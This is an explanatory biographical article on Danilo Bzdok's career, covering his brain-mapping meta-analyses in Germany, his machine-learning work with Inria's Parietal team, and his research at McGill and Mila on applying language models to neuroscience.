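# Danilo Bzdok's career, from brain imaging in Germany to McGill and Mila

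## Medical training and brain mapping in Aachen and Jülich

Danilo Bzdok is a physician and computer scientist who trained mainly in Germany and now works in Montreal. According to the website of his group, the Bzdok Lab, he is an associate professor at McGill University and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federally funded research post, at the Quebec artificial intelligence institute Mila. He began by mapping the brain regions people use to think about one another, and some of his group's work now concerns the inner workings of artificial neural networks.

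The early work relied on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one area work harder, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the cells use up. Haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it is carrying oxygen, so a scanner can detect the change. The scanner takes a reading every few seconds from each of many thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels, often about three millimetres across. Researchers infer what large groups of neurons were doing from this blood signal, which lags the neurons' activity by a few seconds.

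The later work relies on machine learning. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with internal settings, called parameters, that a computer adjusts until the function reproduces the examples in its training data. For instance, a model trained on enough scans labelled by task can identify the task from a new scan. In his second doctoral thesis, *Statistical Learning of Biological Structure in Human Brain Imaging*, Bzdok (2015) called this approach statistical learning. He described it as capturing the regularities between the inputs and outputs of a "black box" without assumptions about the mechanism inside. Such a function may have thousands of parameters (current neural networks have billions), and it can predict very well even though nobody knows why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the study of why a trained model produces its outputs.

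### The first doctorate and its prize

Bzdok studied medicine at RWTH Aachen University, with periods at the Université de Lausanne and Harvard Medical School. He did his first doctoral research at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large national research centre near Aachen. The Bzdok Lab describes the degree as a Ph.D. in brain-imaging neuroscience and dates it to 2012.

Bzdok's thesis, "Functional Specialization for Social Processes in the Human Brain", won the Hans Heimann prize of the DGPPN, the German psychiatric society. The source for both the title and the prize is edX's *Danilo Bzdok*, a short profile on an online-course platform, rather than a library record or an announcement by the society. The society awards the prize jointly to doctoral candidates and their supervisors for the best dissertations in psychiatry and psychotherapy. According to DGPPN's *Hans-Heimann-Preis 2012 verliehen*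 (2012), three pairs received 8,000 euros each that year, of which the supervisor kept 3,000. Bzdok was not among those winners, and edX gives no year for his award. A date soon after 2012 would fit the date of his degree, but that is a guess.

The society gave him a different award, the DGPPN Prize, in November 2016, according to the Jülich Aachen Research Alliance's *Prof. Dr. Dr. Danilo Bzdok Awarded 2016 DGPPN Prize*. By September 2015 he was using the title Dr. med., the German medical doctorate. His Mila profile, *Danilo Bzdok*, lists two doctorates, while his McGill University profile, also titled *Danilo Bzdok*, lists three.

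### Eickhoff, Laird and Fox

Bzdok's senior collaborator in these years was Simon Eickhoff, a physician and neuroscientist at Jülich and Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. Eickhoff helped develop the statistical method that most of Bzdok's early papers rely on, and was later first examiner of the second thesis. He co-wrote five of the seven original papers that Bzdok listed in that thesis as related work.

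Two Americans, Angela Laird of Florida International University and Peter Fox of the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio, also co-authored four of those five papers. Both had worked on BrainMap, a database that stores the results of published brain-imaging experiments with standard labels for the tasks. The group needed BrainMap to study how a region behaves across thousands of experiments that other laboratories had run for other purposes.

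### From published coordinates to seed regions

An fMRI experiment usually compares two conditions, such as reading a story about someone's beliefs and reading one about a physical event. The published result is a list of peaks, the points where activity differed most, each given as three coordinates in a standard brain. Samples are often small and every task has its quirks, so a single list is weak evidence about what a region does. The group therefore pooled lists from many experiments.

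Bzdok, Langner and colleagues (2013), in *Segregation of the human medial prefrontal cortex in social cognition*, applied this approach to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, where the two hemispheres meet. Social tasks activate this region so reliably that researchers had proposed at least five ways to divide its functions between the lower (ventral) and upper (dorsal) parts: emotional versus cognitive, automatic versus controlled, implicit versus explicit, outcome versus goal, and self versus other. Hardly anyone had tested the division directly.

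The data came from a meta-analysis that the group had published a year earlier. It covered the 68 eligible experiments on perspective-taking published up to 2010, which reported 724 peaks. Volunteers in these experiments had to work out what another person was thinking or intended to do, mostly from cartoons and short stories. The group left out studies of patients and of drugs. It also left out experiments that had searched only part of the brain, which would have biased the count towards regions their designers already favoured.

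The pooling method is activation likelihood estimation (ALE). A reported peak is only roughly in the right place, because brains differ in shape and laboratories align them to different templates. ALE therefore swaps each peak for a three-dimensional bell curve, wider where the experiment had fewer participants. Each experiment then contributes one probability per voxel, and several neighbouring peaks from the same experiment cannot pile up into a larger one. The score of a voxel is the probability that at least one experiment truly activated it:

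ALE = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities from the n experiments. If a voxel's probabilities in three experiments were 0.1, 0.2 and 0, its score would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.28.

Some voxels will score high by chance, so the group calculated the scores that would arise if the experiments were spatially unrelated, keeping the arrangement of peaks within each experiment unchanged. A region counted only if its voxels scored above that chance distribution and formed a cluster that was unlikely to be so large by chance. Because the test measures agreement between experiments, one study with many peaks cannot produce a region by itself.

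Two separate clusters in the medial prefrontal cortex, one centred about three centimetres above the other, qualified as "seeds", or starting regions, for the 2013 study. The group then compared the two regions' links to the rest of the brain.

### Comparing the connections of the two seeds

The group measured those links in two ways that share almost nothing except the seeds.

One was co-activation during tasks. The group searched about 6,500 eligible BrainMap experiments on healthy people and selected those with at least one peak inside a given seed, regardless of task. It then ran ALE on all the peaks from those experiments. A region that shows up in the result tends to be active when the seed is active. To compare the two seeds, the group pooled both sets of experiments, split the pool at random 10,000 times, and checked whether the real difference exceeded the differences from the random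 splits.

The other measure was functional connectivity, the tendency of slow fluctuations in different brain regions to rise and fall together. The group used a public dataset of 139 volunteers, scanned at rest for about eleven minutes with their eyes closed and their minds wandering. For each person, the group extracted the seed's signal over time, removed the variation that head movement and similar effects could explain, and correlated the remainder with the signal of every other grey-matter voxel.

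Bzdok and colleagues accepted a difference between the seeds only where both measures agreed. This was a demanding rule, since a literature database and a resting scan are unlikely to produce the same false result. The ventral seed had stronger links with the nucleus accumbens, which is important for reward, the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the posterior cingulate and retrosplenial cortex, further back along the midline. The dorsal seed had stronger links with regions at the sides of the brain: the inferior frontal gyrus, the middle temporal gyrus, and the temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that appears in most studies of how people infer what others are thinking.

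The group then used BrainMap's task labels to find out what kinds of experiment activate each seed, and did so in both directions. Forward inference gives the probability of activity in the seed during a certain kind of task. Reverse inference gives the probability that a person was doing that kind of task, given activity in the seed. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(task | activity) = P(activity | task) × P(task) / P(activity)

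A brain region that responds to nearly every task will also respond to reward, but its activity is weak evidence that a task involves reward. The group counted only task labels that were linked to a seed in both directions, from task to activity and from activity to task. Reward tasks were more typical of the ventral seed, while perspective-taking and recalling personal memories were more typical of the dorsal one. Social, emotional and face-related tasks were associated with both.

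Several of the older divisions fit these results poorly. The amygdala, a structure central to emotion, had roughly balanced links with the two seeds, which counts against a split between an emotional lower part and a cognitive upper part. The results also count against a split between self and other, because the dorsal seed responded both to recalling one's own past and to inferring what others were thinking. The group proposed instead that the ventral part evaluates what matters now, driven by incoming signals, while the dorsal part builds more abstract scenarios from within. This proposal goes beyond the data because it relies on other laboratories' conclusions about the nucleus accumbens, the temporo-parietal junction and other regions, and it depends on those conclusions being right.

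### The default mode network

Nearly all the regions on both lists belong to the default mode network, a set of linked brain regions that are active at rest and when people think about others, the past and the future. In the 2013 results, the ventral seed was associated with the network's midline parts and the dorsal seed with its outer parts.

The group had encountered the network before. In *Introspective Minds* (2012), Schilbach, Bzdok and colleagues, including Eickhoff, Laird and Fox, ran meta-analyses of emotional tasks, social tasks and rest. All three overlapped in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex and the medial parietal cortex. This may be because people left alone in a scanner drift into thinking about themselves and others, though the overlap doesn't prove it, since a region can take part in two activities for different reasons. The network was also medically relevant to a group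 interested in psychiatry, as JARA notes its close connection with schizophrenia, autism and depression.

The medial prefrontal cortex may have more than two subregions, but a study that starts from two seeds cannot reveal a third. *The default mode network and social understanding of others*, a 2014 review of connectivity studies, favoured three: a dorsal one, a ventral one tied to the memory structures of the temporal lobe, and an anterior one in the network's midline core.

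### What such a map cannot show

A map of this kind records where brain activity accompanies a task, but does not show whether a person could do the task without that region. Bzdok and colleagues also cautioned that linking a task to a region does not mean the region serves only that task. Otti, Wohlschlaeger and Noll-Hussong (2015) took up the question of necessity in *Is the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Necessary for Theory of Mind?* They scanned 20 healthy people who watched moving triangles, a well-established test of the tendency to interpret behaviour in terms of mental states, and detected no medial prefrontal activation during the task. The sample was small, and activity may have been present below the statistical threshold, so the result gives only some reason to doubt that the region is necessary.

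Brain damage provides better evidence of whether a region is necessary. Patients with ventral damage can lose the ability to understand what others feel while still understanding what they think, which suggests that the ventral part is needed for understanding feelings. Whether the dorsal part is necessary remains unclear because injuries confined to it are rare.

Functional connectivity, like the other measure, cannot show whether two regions that fluctuate together are linked by a direct nerve fibre or through several intermediate stations. For evidence of direct links, the group could compare its 2013 result with fibre-tracing studies in monkeys. The result was in line with these studies, which had found direct connections to the reward area from the ventral part but none from the dorsal part. It did not show other connections known from anatomy, such as those between the dorsal part and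 the precuneus, at the back of the midline.

BrainMap was also incomplete, with only about a fifth of published imaging studies, and journals prefer positive findings to null ones. The reverse inferences depend on how common each kind of task is in the database, which reflects researchers' choice of topics as much as brain function.

Researchers still pool studies with ALE, and some of the earlier findings have held up. In *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) used ALE to study moral judgment and linked it to the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction, as Bzdok's group had in 2012. Eickhoff and Fox are still working on the method's statistics. Most recently, they worked with Frahm, Patil and colleagues (2025) on how to set significance thresholds, in *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding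 in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis*.

### Parcellation

The 2013 study compared two predefined regions. In other papers of the period, the group used parcellation, which divides a brain region into parts according to how each part is connected or behaves. The researcher computes a connectivity profile for every voxel in the region, and a clustering algorithm groups voxels with similar profiles. The researcher doesn't specify where the borders should run, but still has to decide how many parts to accept. Bzdok, Eickhoff, Laird and Fox parcellated the temporo-parietal junction in 2013, and followed this with studies of subdivisions in the posterior medial cortex and the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex.

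Clustering was also Bzdok's introduction to machine learning, at least by his own later classification. In the 2015 thesis, he counted k-means, a common clustering algorithm, among the typical methods of statistical learning.

From 2014 to 2017, the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded *Multi-modal characterization of the brain networks for social interaction*, which extended the programme to the social brain as a whole. The plan was to use meta-analysis to define seeds for functions from face recognition to moral thought, then compare their connections by four measures instead of two. The added measures were nerve-fibre tracts and the way the structure of different regions varies together across people. Clustering would sort the seeds into networks. Eickhoff held the grant until December 2015, and Bzdok took it over in January 2016.

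## Machine learning in Paris and the professorship in Aachen

Bzdok retrained in machine learning while his brain-mapping papers were still coming out. In the acknowledgments of his second thesis, he thanked his colleagues in Düsseldorf and Jülich for their support while he was away at mathematics classes, and his family for understanding his decision not to practise medicine. He also made three research stays near Paris as a visiting PhD student, the last for twelve months.

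### The Parietal team

Bzdok's hosts were the Parietal team of Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. The team worked at Neurospin, a brain-imaging centre in Saclay that belongs to the French atomic energy commission. Bertrand Thirion led the team and became the third supervisor of Bzdok's thesis. According to Collège de France's *Bertrand Thirion*, he had trained in applied mathematics, written his doctorate on the statistics of functional brain images, and joined Inria Saclay in 2006.

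In *neuroimaging posts* on his website, Gaël Varoquaux described the team's day-to-day work in 2014 as writing machine-learning and statistics code. The best-known result is scikit-learn, a free Python library of standard machine-learning methods. Parietal took over the project in 2010, according to Inria's *Équipe Scikit-learn*, and Inria hired Olivier Grisel as a senior engineer for it in 2013. Bzdok is a core developer of nilearn, a related library for brain scans. He recalled in the thesis that Varoquaux and two others corrected him whenever his code strayed from the Python style guide.

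Michael Eickenberg, another co-author, compared image-recognition networks with the human visual system, in work that Varoquaux reported on the same site. So Bzdok had a colleague who was relating neural networks to the brain years before his own group studied the inside of such networks, though this does not show that Eickenberg's work influenced him. Varoquaux was later an invited professor at McGill and Mila from 2019 to 2020, according to Academia Europaea's *Gael Varoquaux*.

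### A Düsseldorf degree

According to the title page of his thesis, Bzdok earned his computer science doctorate at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, though biographies disagree about where he earned it. He submitted the thesis to the Faculty of Mathematics and Natural Sciences in September 2015, from the university's computer science institute. Eickhoff was the first examiner and Stefan Conrad, of the same faculty, was the second. The oral examination took place on 25 January 2016.

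McGill University's *Danilo Bzdok, MD, PhD* and the Bzdok Lab's website both place the degree at INRIA Saclay and Neurospin, and the lab dates it to 2016. The Org's *Danilo Bzdok*, a profile on a site that collects organisation charts, names the University of Düsseldorf and calls the Paris period postdoctoral. These accounts are compatible. Bzdok did at least part of the research at Saclay, but Düsseldorf granted the degree, and researchers who work away from their university often name the laboratory instead. The Paris period was also literally postdoctoral, because Bzdok already held one doctorate.

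Mila credits him with two doctorates and McGill with three, a discrepancy that is harder to reconcile. Both profiles list doctorates in neuroscience and computer science, and Mila separately calls him a medical doctor by training. In 2016 JARA gave his titles as Dr. med. and Dr. rer. nat., the latter a German doctorate in the natural sciences. German physicians can practise without a doctorate, and the Dr. med. requires its own dissertation. The Jülich thesis may therefore have earned him the Dr. med., in which case McGill's third degree would be his medical qualification, counted separately. This inference could be checked against the title page of the first thesis.

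### One model for resting and task scans

Parietal's influence is easiest to see in the last project of the thesis. Brain-imaging researchers had plenty of scans of people at rest, but far fewer labelled with the task the person was doing. They usually searched the resting scans for brain networks and analysed the task scans separately. In *Semi-Supervised Factored Logistic Regression for High-Dimensional Neuroimaging Data* (2015), Bzdok, Eickenberg and colleagues trained a single model on both.

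Half of the model is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the input x is a brain map of 79,941 voxel values, and the compressed version z has between 5 and 100 numbers:

z = W₀x + b₀

x′ = W₁z + b₁

The matrices W₀ and W₁ hold the weights, b₀ and b₁ are constants, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared difference between x and x′. The model has too few numbers in the middle to copy the map, so training finds a small set of activity patterns whose weighted sums approximate it. Bzdok and his co-authors made W₁ the transpose of W₀, so that the same pattern both measures a component and rebuilds it.

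A linear autoencoder of this kind finds the same space as principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that identifies the directions in which data vary most. The sparse autoencoders in his group's later research typically have a hidden layer that is wider than the input and has most of its units at zero.

The other half is a classifier, which predicts the task from a labelled map:

P(task | x) = softmax(V₁(V₀x + c₀) + c₁)

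V₀ compresses the map, V₁ turns the compressed version into one score per task, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is logistic regression with its weight matrix split, or "factored", into two. The halves meet because V₀ and W₀ are the same matrix, so the patterns have to serve for both reconstructing resting maps and telling tasks apart. The joint loss, which training minimises, sets the balance:

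L = λ L_LR + (1 − λ) L_AE / N_rest + Ω

L_LR, the classification loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct task. The value of −ln p is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. L_AE is the reconstruction error on the resting maps, N_rest is the number of those maps, and Ω penalises large weights. The model is purely a classifier at λ = 1 and purely an autoencoder at λ = 0.

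### What the accuracy figures compare

The data came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Bzdok and colleagues used 8,650 labelled maps from 498 people doing 18 tasks, such as guessing a card for money, moving the tongue, or judging whether shapes on a screen were moving intentionally. They also used 8,000 unlabelled maps from 200 people at rest.

They first compared the factored classifier with a two-step approach, which finds components without using the labels and then trains a classifier on them. For the first step, they used PCA, an autoencoder, sparse PCA (whose components involve few voxels) and independent component analysis (ICA, whose components are as statistically independent as possible). They tested each model on a fifth of the data that it had not seen. Guessing would have been right 5.6% of the time.

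| Method | 5 components | 20 components | 50 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored classifier | 95.7% | 97.3% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| ICA | 37.5% | 81.0% | 84.2% | 87.3% |
| Sparse PCA | 32.2% | 78.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| PCA | 45.1% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| Autoencoder | 44.2% | 63.2% | 77.0% | 76.6% |

The gap is widest with five components. The largest variations in brain maps don't necessarily distinguish tasks, so if a method ignores the labels, all five components can capture variations that don't help tell the tasks apart.

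However, the factored classifier in this table ran at λ = 1, so it used neither the autoencoder half nor any resting scans. The comparison therefore supports learning components and classes together, but does not show whether unlabelled data helps. A referee asked about this choice in the reviews published by NIPS (now NeurIPS). Bzdok and his co-authors replied that they had left out the resting data to isolate the benefit of joint learning.

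Other experiments did test the resting data, and the benefit was smaller. With 20 components, accuracy rose from 97.3% at λ = 1 to 97.8% at λ = 0.5. In its reply to the referees, the group reported a gain of 10% when the model learned from only 100 task maps and 100 resting maps, and 2% with 1,000 of each. The resting data therefore helped most in small studies, which are the norm in brain imaging.

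The components also worked on other scans. The group applied them to ARCHI, a French dataset of 1,404 maps from 78 people doing 18 tasks, and trained a new classifier on the result. With 100 components, accuracy was 75.8% when the components came from task data alone, 79.2% when they came from resting data alone, and 82.2% with a mixture. With only five components, task data alone did best.

One referee asked whether the resting scans carried real information about brain function or merely favoured smooth, continuous patches. As a control, the referee suggested replacing the resting data with an arbitrary penalty that also favours compact patches. The group replied by describing how the components' appearance changed with λ, which is weaker evidence than the control would have been.

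On a harder test with 38 tasks, ordinary logistic regression on all the voxels reached 77.7%, while the factored classifier reached 94.4% with 20 components and 94.2% with 100. The group attributed the difference to compression, but compression can't explain the result with 100 components. A linear classifier for 38 tasks needs at most 38 independent patterns, so the factored version with 100 components can express exactly the same classifiers as the ordinary one. Its improvement must come from how training and the penalties act on a two-layer model.

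### Reading the learned patterns

Multiplying the two weight matrices gives a map for each task, with one weight per voxel. The group compared each map with the average brain activity during its task. For ordinary logistic regression on the 18 tasks, the mean correlation was 0.28, and the weights looked scattered. For the factored models, the mean correlation reached 0.69 with 20 or 100 components, and the weights formed continuous patches, as real brain activity does.

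These maps show tasks rather than single components. For the components, Bzdok offered what he called qualitative evidence in the thesis. He plotted one of 20 components at several values of λ, and it changed gradually from a pattern typical of rest to one typical of tasks. He hoped that such components might lead to the "building blocks" of thought, but the paper has no test of whether any one of them corresponds to a mental operation.

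Elsewhere in the thesis he wrote that crucial challenges for brain imaging might lie in "enabling mechanistic interpretability and understanding". The phrase shows that Bzdok wanted more from a model than accurate predictions. In AI research, mechanistic interpretability now means explaining a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts, but Bzdok was writing about models of brain data, so his use of the term doesn't show that he was already interested in how AI systems work.

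### Junior professor in Aachen

Bzdok returned to Aachen as a junior professor, a German post roughly equivalent to assistant professor. According to JARA, his field was social and affective neuroscience, in the university hospital's department of psychiatry. edX says he headed the section of that name "since September" but gives no year. In 2016, the year he took over the DFG grant, he signed a preprint as professor, with affiliations to Aachen, JARA and Parietal. The earliest doctoral student on the Bzdok Lab's list of former members, Julius Kernbach, joined in 2017 and later became a neurosurgeon in Aachen.

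In November 2016 he received the DGPPN Prize for work that combined his two kinds of training. According to JARA, the group had applied machine learning to patient data from several clinics and found that the left part of the medial prefrontal cortex plays a major role in depression. He had mapped this region in healthy volunteers a few years before. The society awarded a total of 15,000 euros for basic and clinical research that year. In 2017 he was the only scientist from Germany to receive a Rising Star award from the Association for Psychological Science in the United States.

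### Classical statistics and statistical learning

Moving between fields gave Bzdok two ideas of what counts as a result. He described them as a "culture clash" in *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience* (2016).

In classical statistics, the researcher chooses a model, such as a straight-line relation between a task and the activity of a voxel, then uses the data to estimate the model's few parameters and test hypotheses about them. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. In statistical learning, the researcher starts with a flexible family of functions, picks the one that best fits the training data, and tests it on data not used for training.

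Classical statistics and statistical learning each suit the conditions in which they developed. Ronald Fisher developed much of classical testing in the 1920s for problems such as the effect of fertilisers on potato varieties, with few variables and calculations done by hand. A brain scan has tens of thousands of voxels, and a study often has far fewer people. If all the voxels enter an ordinary regression together, infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well. Brain researchers had avoided this problem by running a separate regression for each voxel, but that meant tens of thousands of tests, some of which would come out significant by chance. Statistical learning handles all the voxels at once by adding constraints, such as the assumption that most voxels are irrelevant. It risks overfitting, where a model learns accidents of the training data and then fails on new cases.

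Bzdok treated statistics and machine learning as ends of a continuum and did not think either was better in general. *Statistics versus machine learning* (2018), which he wrote with Naomi Altman and Martin Krzywinski, distinguishes them by purpose: statistics is used to infer something about a population from a sample, and machine learning to find patterns that predict new cases. In *Exploration, inference and prediction in neuroscience and biomedicine* (2019), Bzdok and John Ioannidis, known for his work on unreliable research findings, advised researchers to first decide whether they want insight into a mechanism or accurate predictions, rather than choose a method by its label.

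Even a single variable can differ significantly between two groups and still be a poor predictor of who belongs to which. Suppose a brain measure is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher in patients than in healthy people, and a study has 1,000 people in each group. The test statistic is 0.2 × √(1000/2), or about 4.5, which gives a p-value below 0.00001. But the two groups overlap almost completely. If the measure is normally distributed, the best possible cut-off puts only 54% of people in the correct group, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 10,000 people per group, the p-value would be far smaller, but the accuracy would still be 54%. The difference is real and may be a clue to the disease, but it is too small to be useful for diagnosis.

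### Prediction without explanation

The opposite case, in which a model predicts well but explains little, matters more for Bzdok's later work. His thesis gives the example of machine translation, where systems that learned from large collections of text had overtaken systems built on linguists' grammar rules.

His own 2015 experiment is a closer test. The salt-and-pepper maps came from an ordinary classifier that the group considered good at identifying tasks, although hardly anyone could have recognised the tasks from its weights. This can happen when voxels share noise. Suppose voxel A carries a task signal plus noise, and voxel B carries only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts B from A, which cancels the noise and makes the prediction excellent, but it also gives B a large weight even though B does not respond to the task. A reader who took the weights for a map of brain activity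 would be wrong about B.

A low correlation with average activity therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad, nor does a high one prove that it explains anything. The factored model's smoother maps show where activity differs between tasks, as the averages already did, but not how the brain carries out a task. Accurate predictions for new people don't show this either. If patients move more than healthy volunteers in the scanner, a model can identify them by the traces of movement, and it will keep doing so in every hospital where patients move more.

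So good prediction does not guarantee explanation. The stronger claim that a model must lose accuracy to become readable did not hold in this experiment, because the factored classifier was both more accurate and easier to read.

### Linear and deep models on UK Biobank scans

All the models in the 2015 paper were linear. The group had tried several non-linear functions in the compressed layer, but each lowered the accuracy. Bzdok and colleagues suspected they had too few scans. If so, deep learning, which stacks many non-linear layers, should have had an advantage on larger datasets.

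Marc-Andre Schulz, Thomas Yeo and colleagues, including Bzdok, tested this in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (2020). UK Biobank is a health study of half a million volunteers, many of whom have had brain scans. The group trained linear, moderately non-linear and deep models to predict age and sex, using increasingly large samples of up to nearly 10,000 people. On two standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes, the deep models clearly performed best. On the brain scans, the linear models did about as well as the deep ones and were still improving at the largest sample sizes.

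The result held for the models and data of the time, but Anees Abrol and colleagues soon challenged it in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* (2021). They argued that such comparisons often gave deep networks features that researchers had already extracted, which removed the networks' main advantage. When the networks learned directly from structural brain images, they outperformed the standard methods and kept improving as the samples grew.

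Sample size remained a problem for targets that are harder to predict than age and sex. Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues returned to it for cognitive abilities and mental health in *Performance reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction* (2024). They estimated that going from 1,000 to a million participants would improve performance three- to ninefold, but that accuracy would still be too low for some clinical uses.

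## The move to McGill and Mila and the work on language models

Bzdok moved from Aachen to Montreal in 2019 or early 2020, judging by the Bzdok Lab's website. His institutional profiles do not date the move. The website lists two former master's students with the dates 2019 to 2021, and its oldest outline for his McGill course is from 2020. Kernbach, his doctoral student from Aachen, left the group in 2019.

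His McGill post is in the Department of Biomedical Engineering, part of the Faculty of Medicine, and he has cross-appointments at the School of Computer Science and the Montreal Neurological Institute. His tie to Mila seems to have become closer. Mila's *How LLMs can push the boundaries of health research* (2024) calls him an Associate Academic Member, while his current Mila profile lists him as a Core Academic Member.

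### The CIFAR chair and IVADO

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) appointed Bzdok a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2020 and renewed the chair in 2025. The chair is a research award for people who already hold a university post, and it funds their research and the training of students. CIFAR runs the programme under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a federal plan to attract AI researchers and keep them in Canada. The programme also helped fund Bzdok's 2025 study of autism diagnosis.

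Bzdok was also a scientific co-director of IVADO, a publicly funded AI consortium of Université de Montréal, McGill, HEC Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and Université Laval. He held this post by May 2024, the date of IVADO's *Interview with Danilo Bzdok, Scientific Co-Director, Research Programs and Academic Relations* (2024). He used the same title in February 2025, when he reported on a workshop about language models that IVADO had organised with the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

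It is unclear whether he still holds the post. CIFAR's profile, which dates from after the 2025 renewal, lists him as co-director, but IVADO's *Autism* (2026), published in August, describes him only as a researcher in its AI and neuroscience group. IVADO should know its own staff, but an article about a scientific study could easily omit an administrative title.

### From population scans to language models

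Bzdok's first work in Montreal continued the large-sample brain research he had begun in Aachen. The papers on his McGill University profile include a 2018 study of the default mode network in 10,000 UK Biobank participants and two papers from 2020, one on sex differences in the anatomy of the "social brain" and one on loneliness and the default mode network. This work covered largely the same regions he had mapped as a doctoral student, but he now studied how they differ from person to person.

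A later study of 38,527 participants compared the cerebellum, at the back of the head, with the cerebral cortex. When the structure of a region in one varied across people together with that of a region in the other, the two regions tended to be on the same side. This was unexpected because the main nerve pathways between the cerebellum and the cortex cross to the opposite side.

His best-known Montreal co-author is Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who founded Mila. With Gesa Hartwigsen, a neuroscientist in Leipzig, they reviewed the differences between the brain's two halves in *How does hemispheric specialization contribute to human-defining cognition?* (Hartwigsen et al., 2021). They argued that language, logical reasoning and an understanding of how the world is structured arise when specialised local modules, some of them stronger in one hemisphere, cooperate flexibly. They compared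 this arrangement with dual-process theories, which divide thinking into fast, automatic and slow, deliberate kinds.

The review treats the brain as a source of "computational design principles". One of Bzdok's current master's students, David Payette, is looking for ideas in brain asymmetry that could improve language models.

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, typically to predict the next word or a missing one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which represent each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly update that list using the surrounding words. An operation called attention determines how much each of the other words contributes, depending on the text.

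Such models offered a way around the shortage of data that had limited his work on brain scans. In the IVADO interview, Bzdok said that many areas of neuroscience still lacked the data to answer their questions. His solution was transfer learning, in which researchers train a model on a large general dataset and then adapt it to a small specialised one. A network already trained on French text may need only a few thousand medical reports to learn to distinguish one kind of report from another, although that many would be far too few for it to learn French.

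### Proposals for neuroscience

Bzdok set out this programme with Siva Reddy, a language-processing researcher at McGill and Mila, and other co-authors. Bzdok, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Data science opportunities of large language models for neuroscience and biomedicine*, made four main proposals:

- Language models could add labels to existing datasets, for example by rating the emotional tone of a text.
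- They could summarise research across specialisms that rarely read one another's work.
- They could combine different kinds of data about the brain.
- They could help determine which psychological concepts best describe what the brain does.

Much of this depends on putting biological data into a form that the models can process. Transformers work on sequences, so DNA, a sequence of four chemical letters, and the amino acids of a protein are easy cases, but a brain scan has no natural reading order. Bzdok told Mila that a central question of the article was how to re-express neuroscientific data as sequences.

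McGill University's *New paper argues that Large Language Models can reveal breakthroughs* describes a more distant prospect, in which specialised models exchange information. A model trained on genetics might work with one trained on brain images to find candidate drugs for neurodegeneration, while a neuroscientist directs them and checks the output. Bzdok accepted that language models sometimes confidently make false statements, but expected them to save a lot of time even if a panel of experts had to verify every result.

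In 2024 he also told McGill that researchers might make clinical progress "even if we don't fully grasp the way they reach conclusions", so he was willing to accept prediction without explanation, at least for some purposes. This is reasonable for a drug candidate, because a clinical trial can show whether the drug works however the model found it, but it would be a poor basis for rewriting a diagnostic manual, because doctors need to know the reasons for a change.

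### Auditing neuroscientists' concepts

The most ambitious of the four proposals is about psychological concepts. In the IVADO interview, Bzdok suggested using language models to "audit and edit" the ones that neuroscientists take for granted. A researcher who designs an experiment on working memory, for example, assumes that working memory is a single thing with a counterpart in the brain. If that assumption is wrong, the experiment will still produce a map, but its label will be misleading. Bzdok's early work ran this risk because it relied on BrainMap's labels for social, emotional and reward tasks.

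One objection is that language models learn these concepts from us. A model trained on neuroscience papers learns the field's mistakes along with its vocabulary, and the more often an assumption appears in those papers, the more firmly the model learns it. If the model then sorts experiments into the familiar categories, that is hardly independent support for them. There is also disagreement about how much the models understand. Bzdok (2025), in *AI Meets Neuroscience*, reported that speakers at the Berkeley workshop debated whether language models capture human text meaningfully or only approximate its statistics.

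The objection is strongest when researchers ask a model for its opinion. It is weaker when they test the model's categories against something other than text, such as by checking whether a new grouping of symptoms predicts brain activity or response to treatment better than the old one. Researchers can also use a model to find conflicts within human writing, such as differences between experts' manuals and what experts write about their patients.

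The group's work on psychedelics applies the proposal about labelling. Bzdok and two co-authors had earlier looked for patterns in 6,850 accounts of hallucinogenic experiences. In *Large language models auto-profile conscious awareness changes under psychedelic drug effects*, listed on his Mila profile, he and colleagues including Robin Carhart-Harris and Steven Laureys had language models devise the rating scales as well as apply them. The models produced more than two million ratings, enough to tell 30 substances apart.

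Researchers usually study such experiences with questionnaires, which cover only what their designers thought to ask about. But people who write about a drug generally know what they took and have often read about its supposed effects, so some of the differences may reflect expectations rather than pharmacology. Several of the lab's current members work on psychedelics, including Ryan McPhedrain, who studies their effects on the brain's two hemispheres.

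### The background to the autism study

The group's most prominent language-model study is about autism. No blood test, genetic test or brain scan can replace a clinician's judgement in diagnosing autism. Bzdok's main partner on the study was Laurent Mottron, a psychiatrist at Université de Montréal who has made more than 3,000 autism diagnoses.

Mottron and Bzdok had already argued, in *Diagnosing as autistic people increasingly distant from prototypes* (2021), that the autism diagnosis had become so broad that it was holding back research. They held that clinicians were better at recognising autism than at defining it, much as people reliably agree on which birds are more typical without having a definition of a bird. They wanted researchers to study the most typical cases separately.

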